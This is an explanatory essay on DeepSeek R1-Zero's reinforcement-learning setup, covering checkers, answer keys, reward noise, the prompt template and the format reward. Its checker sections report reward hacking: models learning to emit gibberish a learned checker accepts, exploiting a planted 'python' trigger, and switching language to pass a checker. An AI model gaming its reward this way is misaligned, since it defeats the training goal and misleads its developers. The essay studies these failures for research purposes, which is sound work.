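DeepSeek asked an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write short programs that generate test inputs. It asked for inputs large enough to make slow programs exceed the time limit. The prompt included a worked example about counting certain substrings in a piece of text, with sample generators that produce long random strings and awkward ones, such as a single letter repeated many times or two letters alternating.

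DeepSeek then filtered the tests. It first ran submissions known to be correct and threw out any test they failed, since the fault had to be in the test. From the remaining tests, it picked sets that caught the errors in submissions known to be incorrect.

The first step matters because models often write bad tests. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote for repairing a training environment were defective and rejected the reference solution. The second step gives earlier programmers an indirect influence. The incorrect submissions probably came from contestants on these sites. In that case, the chosen tests are good at catching the mistakes that people tend to make, but they might miss different kinds of mistakes made by a model.

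DeepSeek describes this procedure for R1's data. It may have made R1-Zero's hidden tests the same way, but it doesn't say whether it did.

### How often checkers reject correct answers

A checker's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts. Huang and colleagues measured both on model responses to problems from four mathematics training sets. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to decide which responses were correct, and its labels closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

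More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But they accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, one checker accepted only 47%. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers as the models improved, apparently because stronger models solve more complicated problems, whose answers are harder to match.

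*TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) examined the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. A small model descended from R1 attempted the problems in Big-Math, a dataset filtered to keep only answers that a program could verify. The checker still rejected about 226,000 responses, and 38.5% of these were correct. (The paper's abstract makes this sound like a share of all responses.) The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then notation, such as x > 2 in one and the interval (2, ∞) in the other.

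Xu and colleagues also studied R1-Zero-like training on 5,000 hard problems from this set. The checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts. In the early stages, it found no correct rollout for half of the problems, when the true figure was about 35%. The model had solved the other 15% or so of the problems at least once, but every rollout on them scored 0, so the model learned nothing from them.

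To fix this, the researchers trained a small language model to recheck each rejected answer. Using this checker in training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5%. Most of the gain came from a test the researchers had built from hard-to-check answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Scores on the other three tests moved up or down by about a point. Wrong rejections seem to have mostly deprived this model of practice with hard-to-check answers, with little effect on its skill at ordinary contest problems.

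Huang and colleagues found a somewhat broader benefit from a similar arrangement. When a language model rechecked the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, the average score over six mathematics tests was 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. The score on AIME rose from 15.3% to 20.4%, and training took 25.7% longer.

### Using a language model as the checker

A language model can recognize answers that no rule anticipates, so Huang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model specifically to check answers. On fixed examples, this training raised recall on the difficult cases from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73%.

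When they used the checker to supply rewards, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 iterations, but accuracy, as GPT-4o marked it on the same outputs, later fell steeply. The model was giving answers that consisted of a single symbol such as "{" or a long run of gibberish, and the checker was accepting them. Once a few of these answers had earned rewards by accident, GRPO reinforced them and they became more common.

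This supports DeepSeek's decision to avoid learned reward models, but the danger of reward hacking depends on the kind of model. Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify, a checker that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the trained model's AIME score reached 21.7%. Writing out reasoning seems to give a checker more chances to be misled by a bad answer. In the researchers' separate tests, some checkers that write out their reasoning accepted more than a quarter of the wrong answers that came with a confident explanation, while the version of xVerify used in training accepted about 1%.

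### When the key is wrong

A perfect matching rule is no help if the stored answer is false. Suppose the person who wrote the key for the 1981 problem had forgotten to check the four solutions and stored 0. Suppose also that 12 of the model's 16 rollouts make the same mistake, while 4 reach the true answer. The advantages, ignoring the format reward, are:

| Rollouts | Final answer | Advantage with the correct key | Advantage with the wrong key |
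|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 4 | (√(4a−3) − 1)/2 | +1.73 | −1.73 |

The wrong key reverses every sign. Training now makes the careless solutions more likely, and it pushes each careful one down three times as hard as it pushes each careless one up. Checking the solutions, the kind of habit DeepSeek hoped to see, becomes less likely on this problem.

A misprint in the key would do much less harm. If the stored answer were (√(4a−8) − 1)/2, for example, probably no rollout would match it. Every reward would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the problem. The harmful keys contain a mistake that the model also tends to make. Some builders of open problem sets filter problems with existing models, which catches misprints but keeps a problem if the models make the same mistake as the key-writer.

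Answer keys can contain many errors even when experts write the problems. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems to test AI systems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a new AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

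Epoch doesn't say how many of these had a wrong answer and how many had a faulty question, so 42% isn't the error rate of the key. R1-Zero's keys were probably more reliable overall. Its mathematics problems came from exams and contests, where many students attempt each question and are likely to complain if the official answer is wrong, while few people see a FrontierMath problem. But FrontierMath shows how many mistakes can survive expert review, and they are more likely to survive in hard problems, because few people can check them.

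### How much error training can tolerate

Reinforcement learning can succeed in spite of a great many marking errors if they are random. Suppose a checker accepts a share w of wrong answers and rejects a share c of correct ones. A wrong answer then earns w on average and a correct one earns 1 − c, so correct answers are ahead by

J = 1 − w − c

GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so this difference, J, determines what the model learns. While J is positive, training still favours correct answers on average, though more weakly than with an error-free checker. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two kinds of checker on MATH-500, a standard set of contest problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which makes J about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which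 makes J about 0.50.

Training can work with a much smaller J than that. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that right answers to those questions scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. J was then 0.2, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. When they flipped the rewards for half of the questions, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

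These results suggest that a modest number of random errors in DeepSeek's answer keys would have done little damage, but not every model is as robust. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Some Qwen models also improve when their rewards are completely random, so their tolerance of errors may come partly from pretraining. In experiments with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, random errors lowered final scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

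The formula for J assumes that the errors don't depend on what the model writes or on the question. Wrong keys that match the model's mistakes break this assumption. In a study that deliberately used such keys, the average score on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A method for correcting random errors didn't help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate.

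The worst errors are those that the model can learn to trigger. In another experiment in the survey, researchers set simple arithmetic tasks and made the checker accept any response containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. When the trigger was instead a response that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because trying to solve the problems already brought more reward. So an error that affects very few responses at first can ruin a training run, even though random errors in 40% of the questions may barely matter.

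On this evidence, the mathematics checker was probably fairly safe, since rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer and so give a model little to exploit. R1-Zero's code tests and multiple-choice questions were easier to pass without a correct solution. But the evidence comes from much smaller models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

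If a checker rejects correct answers, the model can also learn to write its answers in whatever way the checker accepts. When researchers made a checker reject answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

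## What does the prompt template tell the model?

DeepSeek put every training problem into the same template of a few sentences, denoted T in the reward formula. The template was the only human-written text that the model received with every problem.

### The template clause by clause

*DeepSeek-R1* prints the full template, which is well under a hundred words long. It opens with "A conversation between User and Assistant". Without this opening, a mathematics question given to a base model could come from an exam paper, a textbook or a forum thread. The opening identifies the text as a transcript with two speakers, one of whom is there to help. It describes a scene and gives no instructions, which suits a model that hasn't been trained to follow them.

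In the next sentence of the template, the user asks a question and the assistant "solves it". In real conversations, people also respond to a question by asking what it means, objecting to it or recommending a book, but the template leaves no obvious place for these responses. "Solves" also implies that the question has a solution, as exam and contest problems do.

In the template, the assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the user the answer. The words "in the mind" make the thinking private. Private thought is often written as an informal monologue, so the phrase may make hesitations and half-finished ideas a little more likely than "writes out a solution" would. It also suggests that nobody else has to read the reasoning, which might have contributed to R1-Zero's hard-to-read mixture of languages. But the accuracy reward ignored readability, and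 that is probably enough to explain the mixture.

The template then divides the output into two regions. The reasoning goes inside a pair of tags labelled "think" and the answer inside a pair labelled "answer". A short skeleton shows both pairs with placeholder words between them. Each region appears once and in a fixed order, so a model that follows the skeleton can't give an answer, doubt it and go back to thinking. It has to do all its doubting before the answer. (A separate reward enforces the thinking tags.)

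The template ends with the problem, labelled as the user's words, followed by the assistant's label with nothing after it, so the most likely continuation is what the assistant would say. The template doesn't include DeepSeek's request to put mathematical answers in a box, so the model must have received it some other way, perhaps as part of the problem.

### Is "reason first, then answer" only structure?

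DeepSeek claims that the template constrains only structure and doesn't, for example, promote particular ways of solving problems or require the model to reflect. The claim holds by that standard, since nothing in the template recommends checking a result, trying small cases or working backwards.

DeepSeek left out these hints to see how the model would develop without them. If the template had told the model to check its work, the rise of words like "wait" and "verify" during training might have shown only that the model was getting better at following instructions.

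But reasoning before answering is itself a method. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on the tokens before it. The answer can therefore use the reasoning only if the reasoning comes first, and any reasoning written after the answer can only justify it. For a problem that takes ten steps, this order probably matters more than any single hint about strategy.

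Researchers had known for years that asking a model to reason improves its answers. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt was enough to make a model reason through a problem without being shown any examples. DeepSeek's template contains much the same instruction in different words.

The template could also have asked for other methods. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduces the term "prior prompt" for the fixed text that surrounds problems during training. It describes five styles that such a prompt could ask for, including step-by-step reasoning, planning, writing a program to solve the problem, and giving relevant knowledge. The researchers picked the five because they make untrained models behave differently, and they expected the differences to show up after training too.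 A developer could give any of these styles its own pair of tags and then call it a structural format.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reuses DeepSeek's template nearly word for word, but asks the model to "give a summary of the thinking process" once it reaches a conclusion. This is still a request about layout, but the model has to look back over its reasoning to summarize it, which comes close to the reflection that DeepSeek avoided asking for.

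DeepSeek's best defence is that the reward would have led to the same method anyway. If rollouts that work towards an answer are right more often than rollouts that answer immediately, GRPO will reinforce them. The template also doesn't set how much the model should think. A single line between the tags would satisfy it, yet R1-Zero went from writing hundreds of tokens to thousands. So the template does contain a method, though a very general one, and DeepSeek's claim is fair for nearly everything the model writes between the tags.

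### What base models do without a template

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested how the template affects models that have had no reinforcement learning. They gave six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 competition problems with no surrounding text. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response was an attempt to answer the question, however poor.

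Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six models and otherwise continued the text, so the researchers call it a nearly pure base model. It answered more often with the R1-Zero template, as did the Llama model and an older DeepSeek model. The three Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template.

The template's first effect on R1-Zero's own base model was to make it answer questions instead of continuing documents. Without answers, GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. Liu and colleagues also gave each model eight attempts per problem, using the template that suited it best, and counted the problems with at least one correct attempt. All six models solved enough problems for reinforcement learning to have correct answers to reinforce.

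DeepSeek presumably used the template when it measured the model's starting score on AIME, since it would have had little reason to test the model without it. If so, that score already includes whatever help the template gave, and the later rise was in addition to it.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the number of problems a model learns from. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about which token comes next in a passage. Before training, they tried seven versions of the prompt, which differed in their phrasing and in how they marked off the passage. Two included an instruction to list several candidates and pick the most likely. Across the versions, the model's accuracy ranged from 3.0% to 6.0%, and the share of passages on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded ranged from 8.5% to 19.0%. With groups of eight rollouts,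 the best version would therefore have given GRPO more than twice as many useful problems at the start of training as the worst.

The task was unusual, and the model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the exact figures don't apply to mathematics. Dong and colleagues also didn't train with the other versions, although they expect better wording to improve the final result.

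### When the template doesn't suit the model

The Qwen2.5-Math models are popular starting points for repeating DeepSeek's experiment, and for them the R1-Zero template is a handicap. Liu and colleagues tested two of these models on five sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024, before any reinforcement learning. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| What the model read | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
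|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| The question in Qwen's own template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The question in the R1-Zero template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The larger model solved 69% of the problems in MATH-500 when given only the question, and none of them when the question was inside DeepSeek's template. Qwen's template also asks for step-by-step reasoning, so that request can't have caused the drop to zero. The cause must be the rest of the wording or the layout. The model may have reasoned badly in this unfamiliar setting, or it may have written answers that the grading program couldn't find.

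Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. The developers did include question-and-answer data from chat models in pretraining. A model trained on joined questions and answers has learned that a solution comes straight after a question, so anything in between makes the text less familiar. If Liu and colleagues are right, these models have already had something close to supervised fine-tuning, and experiments that start from them don't quite repeat R1-Zero.

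Another of the researchers' experiments fits this explanation. They took a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had extra training on mathematical text and trained it further on problems joined to their solutions. Its average score on the five tests fell from 6.0% to 0.14%. The researchers used the R1-Zero template for reinforcement learning on this model. If they also used it to measure the scores before reinforcement learning, they had created the same clash in Llama that they found in Qwen. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 20.7%, so the model had not permanently lost its ability to solve problems.

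### Three templates and four sets of questions

To see whether a bad start matters in the end, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in twelve ways. They combined three templates (DeepSeek's, Qwen's and none) with four sets of questions:

- 57,000 varied problems from several collections, including AIME
- 12,000 high-school competition problems
- 8,000 grade-school word problems
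- 2,000 questions of basic arithmetic

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards or by the length of the response, because it found that these divisions distort training.

The starting score depended on the template, but with a suitable set of questions, the average score reached about 40% whichever template was used. Given the starting scores in the table, this is a gain of about 32 points with DeepSeek's template, 16 with Qwen's and 7 with none. A research group that reported only the result with DeepSeek's template could claim that reinforcement learning had made the model five times as good. A group that trained without a template would report a modest improvement, even though the two models would be about equally good at mathematics.

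The choice of training questions mattered most with DeepSeek's template, where runs on the narrower question sets levelled off at lower scores. With Qwen's template, training on the grade-school problems gave the highest final score and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a badly matched template destroys the model's ability and that reinforcement learning then rebuilds it. When much of that ability has to be rebuilt, the training questions need to cover a wide range of problems. Otherwise, even easy questions are enough, because they only need to reinforce good reasoning patterns that the model already has.

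It is more accurate to say that the template keeps the model from using its ability than that it "destroys" it. A template doesn't change the model's parameters, and the ability returns as soon as the template is removed. The word "rebuilds" has some support, though. If training only had to teach the model to ignore an unfamiliar preamble, simple arithmetic should have been enough, as grade-school problems were with Qwen's template. The lower scores suggest that, inside DeepSeek's template, the model had to relearn how to approach each kind of problem.

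The wording of DeepSeek's template helped the company's own base model answer questions but stopped a Qwen model from answering them correctly. Nobody could have predicted both effects from the wording alone, because they depend on each model's earlier training data. This makes it harder to say how many human choices a template contains.

### A prompt that recommends "wait"

In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) tried the kind of prompt that DeepSeek had decided against. They trained each of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, twice on mathematics problems, once with a short prompt and once with a long one.

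The short prompt is DeepSeek's template with an extra sentence about the tags and an example answer. The long prompt keeps the tags but describes the reasoning as "akin to a stream of consciousness". It asks for activities such as analysing the question, brainstorming, verifying steps, correcting errors and revisiting earlier steps. It also recommends casual phrases, including "Hmm", "Wait", "Alternatively" and "I wonder...", so that the result resembles human thought. These instructions are a human prior even in DeepSeek's narrow sense, though they describe the style instead of giving the model examples to copy.

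The smaller model did better on the test problems with the short prompt than with the long one, and the larger model did about equally well with both. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model couldn't follow the long prompt's complicated instructions.

The larger model wrote shorter responses with the long prompt, even though the prompt encouraged it to double-check and reconsider. The researchers take this as a sign of more efficient reasoning and therefore recommend detailed prompts. "Efficient" seems fair, since accuracy was about the same. They explain the result by saying that the model was following the guidelines, but this is less certain, because we can't tell from accuracy and length which of the recommended steps the model took.

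DeepSeek's restraint therefore probably reduced accuracy only slightly, and it made the results easier to interpret. If R1-Zero had trained with the long prompt, its frequent use of "wait" would have been no surprise. With the actual template, the word must have come from another source, such as the base model's pretraining data or the reinforcement learning.

### Training with many templates at once

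If training with a single template affects a model, mixing many templates in one run might reduce the effect. Lu and colleagues tried this with three small models, using 13 templates from published models and testing software. Some call for DeepSeek's tags, and some for reasoning in any form. Others begin the response with "Let's think step by step", or have the model check its solution inside a separate pair of tags.

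During training, each problem gets a randomly chosen template. All eight rollouts for the problem use that template, so GRPO only compares rollouts that share a template. Each template also has its own reward for following its layout. Without these rewards, the model mostly did not follow the templates and reasoned in free form.

The researchers explain the idea by splitting up the direction in which training pushes the model. With template k, this direction is

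Gₖ = G_shared + ξₖ

where G_shared is the part that improves mathematical reasoning whatever the template, and ξₖ is the part that comes from the wording, layout and format reward of template k. A run with one template adds the same kind of ξ at every step, and the effect builds up. With many templates, the ξ terms point in different directions and partly cancel, while G_shared remains. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the cancelling is exact.

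They compared their method with ordinary GRPO and with parts of the DAPO method, each using a single template. The training set was the same 8,523 competition problems throughout. The best average scores, in per cent, were:

| Starting model | GRPO, one template | DAPO, one template | Many templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
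| A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |

DAPO is the fairer comparison because the new method uses the same changes to GRPO. The new method gains 1 to 4 points over DAPO. Some of this may be because the researchers tested each model repeatedly during training and reported the best scores, which favours longer runs.

Accuracy in the comparison runs fell sharply after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while the runs with many templates were still improving after 2,000, though their accuracy can also collapse eventually. The researchers also tested the trained Qwen2.5 model with different templates and found similar scores for all of them, so one especially good template is unlikely to explain the gains.

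Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people still designed the set of templates. For the model trained on R1's outputs, they used a commercial language model to help expand the set to 35. They also removed the templates that ask for checking, because this model's outputs already expressed a lot of self-doubt and the extra prompting to check slightly lowered its accuracy.

Mixing templates also can't remove a choice that all of them share. Every kind of template in the set calls for written reasoning, so a preference for reasoning before answering would be part of G_shared and wouldn't cancel. Testing that preference would require adding templates that call for the answer first or don't mention reasoning.

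### What carries over to R1-Zero

None of these experiments retrained DeepSeek-V3-Base with a different template. The only direct evidence about that model is that it answers questions more often with the template than without it. The rest of the evidence comes from much smaller models, several of which had already been trained on questions and answers in some form.

The drop to 0.0% is weak evidence about R1-Zero, because it seems to depend on a peculiarity of the Qwen models. The more relevant result is that different templates tended to reach the same score, though only with a broad set of questions. DeepSeek had such a set, so a differently worded request for reasoning would probably have led to about the same accuracy.

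But this result may not apply to R1-Zero. The small Qwen model can handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time, and Liu and colleagues limited its responses to 3,000. Every template may have led to about 40% because such a small model could do no better in so little space. R1-Zero had room for far longer reasoning, so a phrase that encouraged or discouraged long thinking could have made more difference there.

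The comparison of short and long prompts is also hard to extend to R1-Zero, because the result changed between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and R1-Zero has 671 billion. A model of that size could probably follow the long prompt's advice much better, but it might also need it less.

The collapses in the runs with one template don't seem inevitable at R1-Zero's scale. DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps with a single template and still got its main results. It used more varied problems and a far larger model than those runs did, and it isn't clear which of these differences mattered.

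R1-Zero might even have managed without a template. Suppose, using invented rates, that DeepSeek-V3-Base, given only the question, tried to answer in 1 rollout out of 20, and that half of these attempts were correct. If the checker could find the answers, 2.5% of rollouts would succeed, and about a third of all groups of 16 would contain at least one success. GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, so the model would probably still learn to answer questions, but more slowly. It is harder to say whether it would also learn to reason at length before answering. That would depend on how often its first successful rollouts happened to include reasoning, and so on what the base model had learned from people's writing.

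## What does the format reward teach?

In the template, DeepSeek tells R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The format reward, F in the reward formula, gives the model points for using the first pair. A program searches each rollout for the opening and closing "think" tags but doesn't judge the text between them. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the tags are meant to mark off the model's thought process so that people can interpret and analyse it more easily. DeepSeek doesn't claim that they improve accuracy.

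DeepSeek adds the format reward to the accuracy reward with equal weight. A correct answer in mathematics earns 1, so using the required tags presumably also earns 1, though DeepSeek doesn't state that value.

### Four kinds of rollout

A rollout's reward depends on whether its answer is right and whether it has the tags. If the tags are missing, the reward also depends on whether the answer matcher can still extract an answer, which DeepSeek doesn't say.

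| Rollout | Reward if the matcher can read untagged answers | Reward if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Right, tagged | 2 | 2 |
| Right, untagged | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, tagged | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, untagged | 0 | 0 |

If the matcher can read untagged answers, a wrong answer with tags earns as much as a right answer without them, because the accuracy and format rewards have equal weight. If it can't, the wrong answer earns more. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* uses a similar rule but gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0.5 for correct format, so a right answer without tags earns 1 and a wrong answer with tags earns −0.5.

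GRPO only compares rollouts within a group, so the format reward matters when some rollouts have the tags and others don't. Suppose that, early in training, none of the 16 rollouts for a hard problem is right and 6 have the tags. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the tagged rollouts get an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77. Without a format reward, every advantage would be zero. With it, the model learns only about layout from this problem, though the update also makes the bad algebra in the six tagged rollouts more likely. Over many problems, these mistakes should mostly cancel out because they differ, while the tags are always the same.

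The two rewards can also conflict. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are right, and 2 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones have tags. If the matcher can read untagged answers, the six wrong rollouts with tags get an advantage of +0.38, so training makes them more likely. Without the format reward, their advantage would be −0.58.

Later, when all 16 rollouts have the tags and 4 are right, the right rollouts get a reward of 2 and the wrong ones get 1. Their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without a format reward, because adding 1 to every reward raises the mean by 1 and leaves the differences unchanged. The format reward therefore directly affects training mainly early on, before the model uses the tags every time.

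The one exception is probably a rollout that reaches the token limit while still thinking, since it would have no closing tag. The limit was 32,768 tokens for most of R1-Zero's training. If 12 rollouts finish with wrong answers and 4 reach the limit, the finished ones get an advantage of +0.58 and the unfinished ones −1.73. On problems that are too hard for the model, the format reward therefore favours finishing within the limit. The limit seems to have mattered in practice, because R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled it at step 8,200. So the format reward may have discouraged very long reasoning well after the model had learned the tags, although R1-Zero's responses kept growing.

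### Leaving the format reward out

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models without a format reward. Each rollout earned 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. The base models already followed the required layout fairly often and soon learned to follow it consistently. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a model DeepSeek had trained from the same base with its own method.

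This shows that a model can learn the layout without a separate bonus for it. In this setting, though, the accuracy reward itself taught much of the layout, because the checker looked for the answer only between the "answer" tags and gave a right answer anywhere else a score of 0. The prompt also gave the model more help than DeepSeek's did. It repeated the instruction to use the "answer" tags and ended with an opening "think" tag, so the model only had to close it.

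The similar AIME scores don't isolate the effect of the format reward either, because Hu and colleagues also used PPO instead of GRPO, a different set of problems, and 8,192 rollouts per step instead of DeepSeek's 512. Their result still suggests that R1-Zero could have learned its layout without a format reward, as long as its answer matcher required the tags.

### When a format rule does harm

*SimpleRL-Zoo* tested a rule that looks harsher than DeepSeek's. A boxed final answer earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, but a response without the required box earned −1 even if its answer was right.

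If we add 1 to each of these scores, we get 2 for a right boxed answer, 1 for a wrong boxed answer and 0 for any answer without a box, the same numbers as in the right-hand column of the table above. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect in GRPO, so if DeepSeek's matcher couldn't read untagged answers, its bonus had the same effect as this penalty, with tags in place of a box.

The researchers compared the penalty with a reward for correctness alone. Under the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. In the project's standard run, which had no format rule, the same model's average score on six math tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

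An example suggests why the format penalty hurts a weak model. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which 4 are correct but unboxed and 6 are wrong but boxed. With the penalty, the 6 boxed wrong attempts get an advantage of +1.29 and all the others get −0.77, including the 4 correct ones. A reward for correctness alone would give those 4 an advantage of +1.73. A model that rarely boxes its answers therefore loses much of what it could have learned from its correct attempts.

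A stronger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, had little trouble putting its answers in a box at first, but later in training it lost accuracy and its reasoning became much shorter. This is harder to explain, because a format rule should stop mattering once the model follows it. Unfinished responses could be the cause. A response cut off at the length limit has no box and gets −1, while a hasty wrong answer in a box gets 0. The penalty would then favour shorter reasoning, as observed, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

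### Rewarding only the layout

A third experiment removed the reference answers and kept the format reward. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, gave a response a reward of 1 if it contained a box with valid mathematics inside, and 0 otherwise. A wrong number in a box therefore scored 1, while an empty box or an expression with a stray symbol scored 0.

For about the first 15 steps, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model improved as fast with a reward for format alone as with one for correct answers. This early stage accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. The model trained on format alone then barely improved, even after 100 steps.

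The researchers repeated the comparison with other models. The scores below are percentages averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a third contest set. The last column is the gain from rewarding format divided by the gain from rewarding correct answers.

| Starting model | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Layout rewarded | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
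| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| Llama, 8 billion, with extra training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| A Mistral mathematics model, 7 billion | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |
| DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |

A reward for putting answers in boxes contains no information about how to solve a problem, so much of this gain must come from solutions the models could already produce. The clearest case is DeepSeek-Math, which rose from 1.0% to 27.4% on MATH-500 with this reward. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* measured the same base model at 19.4% on this test before any training, under different settings. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore be the model recovering from a setting in which it couldn't present its answers properly.

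In a separate test by Xin and colleagues, training on layout alone raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points, from 61.7% to 70.1%. By a rough estimate, better presentation could explain about three quarters of that gain. Before training, 87.3% of responses had a valid box and 61.7% were right, so about 71% of the boxed answers were right. Training raised the share with a valid box by 9 points. If 71% of these newly boxed answers were right too, they would add 6.4 points to accuracy. The untrained model also tended to repeat itself, sometimes writing box after box, but this stopped within 15 training steps.

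Reinforcement learning wasn't essential for this. The same model reached 71.3% accuracy when the researchers fine-tuned it on its own outputs, keeping only those with a valid box. Fine-tuning it on worked solutions from the training set instead lowered its accuracy to 51.3%.

### Adding a preferred length

To improve on the layout reward, Xin and colleagues added a second one for length. Let x be the length of a response as a share of the maximum, and let p be the preferred share, normally 0.5. The length reward is

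1 − (1 − x/p)² when x is at most p

1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))² when x is more than p

A response that fills half the available space earns the full 1, and one that fills all of it earns −1. A response with the wrong layout can't earn more than 0 in total, whatever its length.

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.8% when rewarded for both format and correct answers, compared with 53.0% when rewarded only for correct answers. This lead is fragile because more than half of it comes from AIME, where the model tried each of the 30 problems once and solved 10 instead of 8. The Llama and Mistral models did slightly worse with both rewards than with the correctness reward alone, but better than with the format reward alone.

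This method uses no answer key, but it still depends on a human judgement about how long a good solution should be. The exact preference didn't matter much, since values of p from 0.4 to 0.8 gave averages between 55.4% and 57.4%. But its general shape did matter, because when the researchers tried an earlier method that rewards correctness plus sheer length, more than half of the responses were hitting the length limit by step 54.

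### How far the results agree

The three projects' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different rules on models with different starting abilities. A format reward helps a model that can solve problems but presents its answers badly. It adds little for a model that already follows the layout, or that has to follow it to get credit for a right answer. It harms a model that often gets the answer right but the layout wrong and is penalized for the layout. The two Llama results fit this account, since the Llama model that improved with a format reward had already had extra training in mathematics, and the one that collapsed hadn't.

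The account doesn't establish whether early effects persist. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers eventually improved the model more than rewarding layout did, so what the model learned early about layout didn't determine the final result. But Qwen-2.5-7B's late decline in *SimpleRL-Zoo* suggests that a format rule can cause problems long after a model seems to have learned it.

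Nobody has retrained R1-Zero itself without its format reward. The "think" tags probably improved accuracy less than a box around the final answer would have, because they don't make the answer easier for the matcher to read unless it depends on them. The model probably learned the tags quickly, since its base model was large and the template spelled them out. The format reward's most likely lasting effects are the separation between thinking and answer and some pressure to finish within the length limit.

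### What the tags separate

The closing "think" tag separates R1-Zero's thinking from its final answer. A program checks the answer, but no rule grades the thinking for logic, clarity or language.

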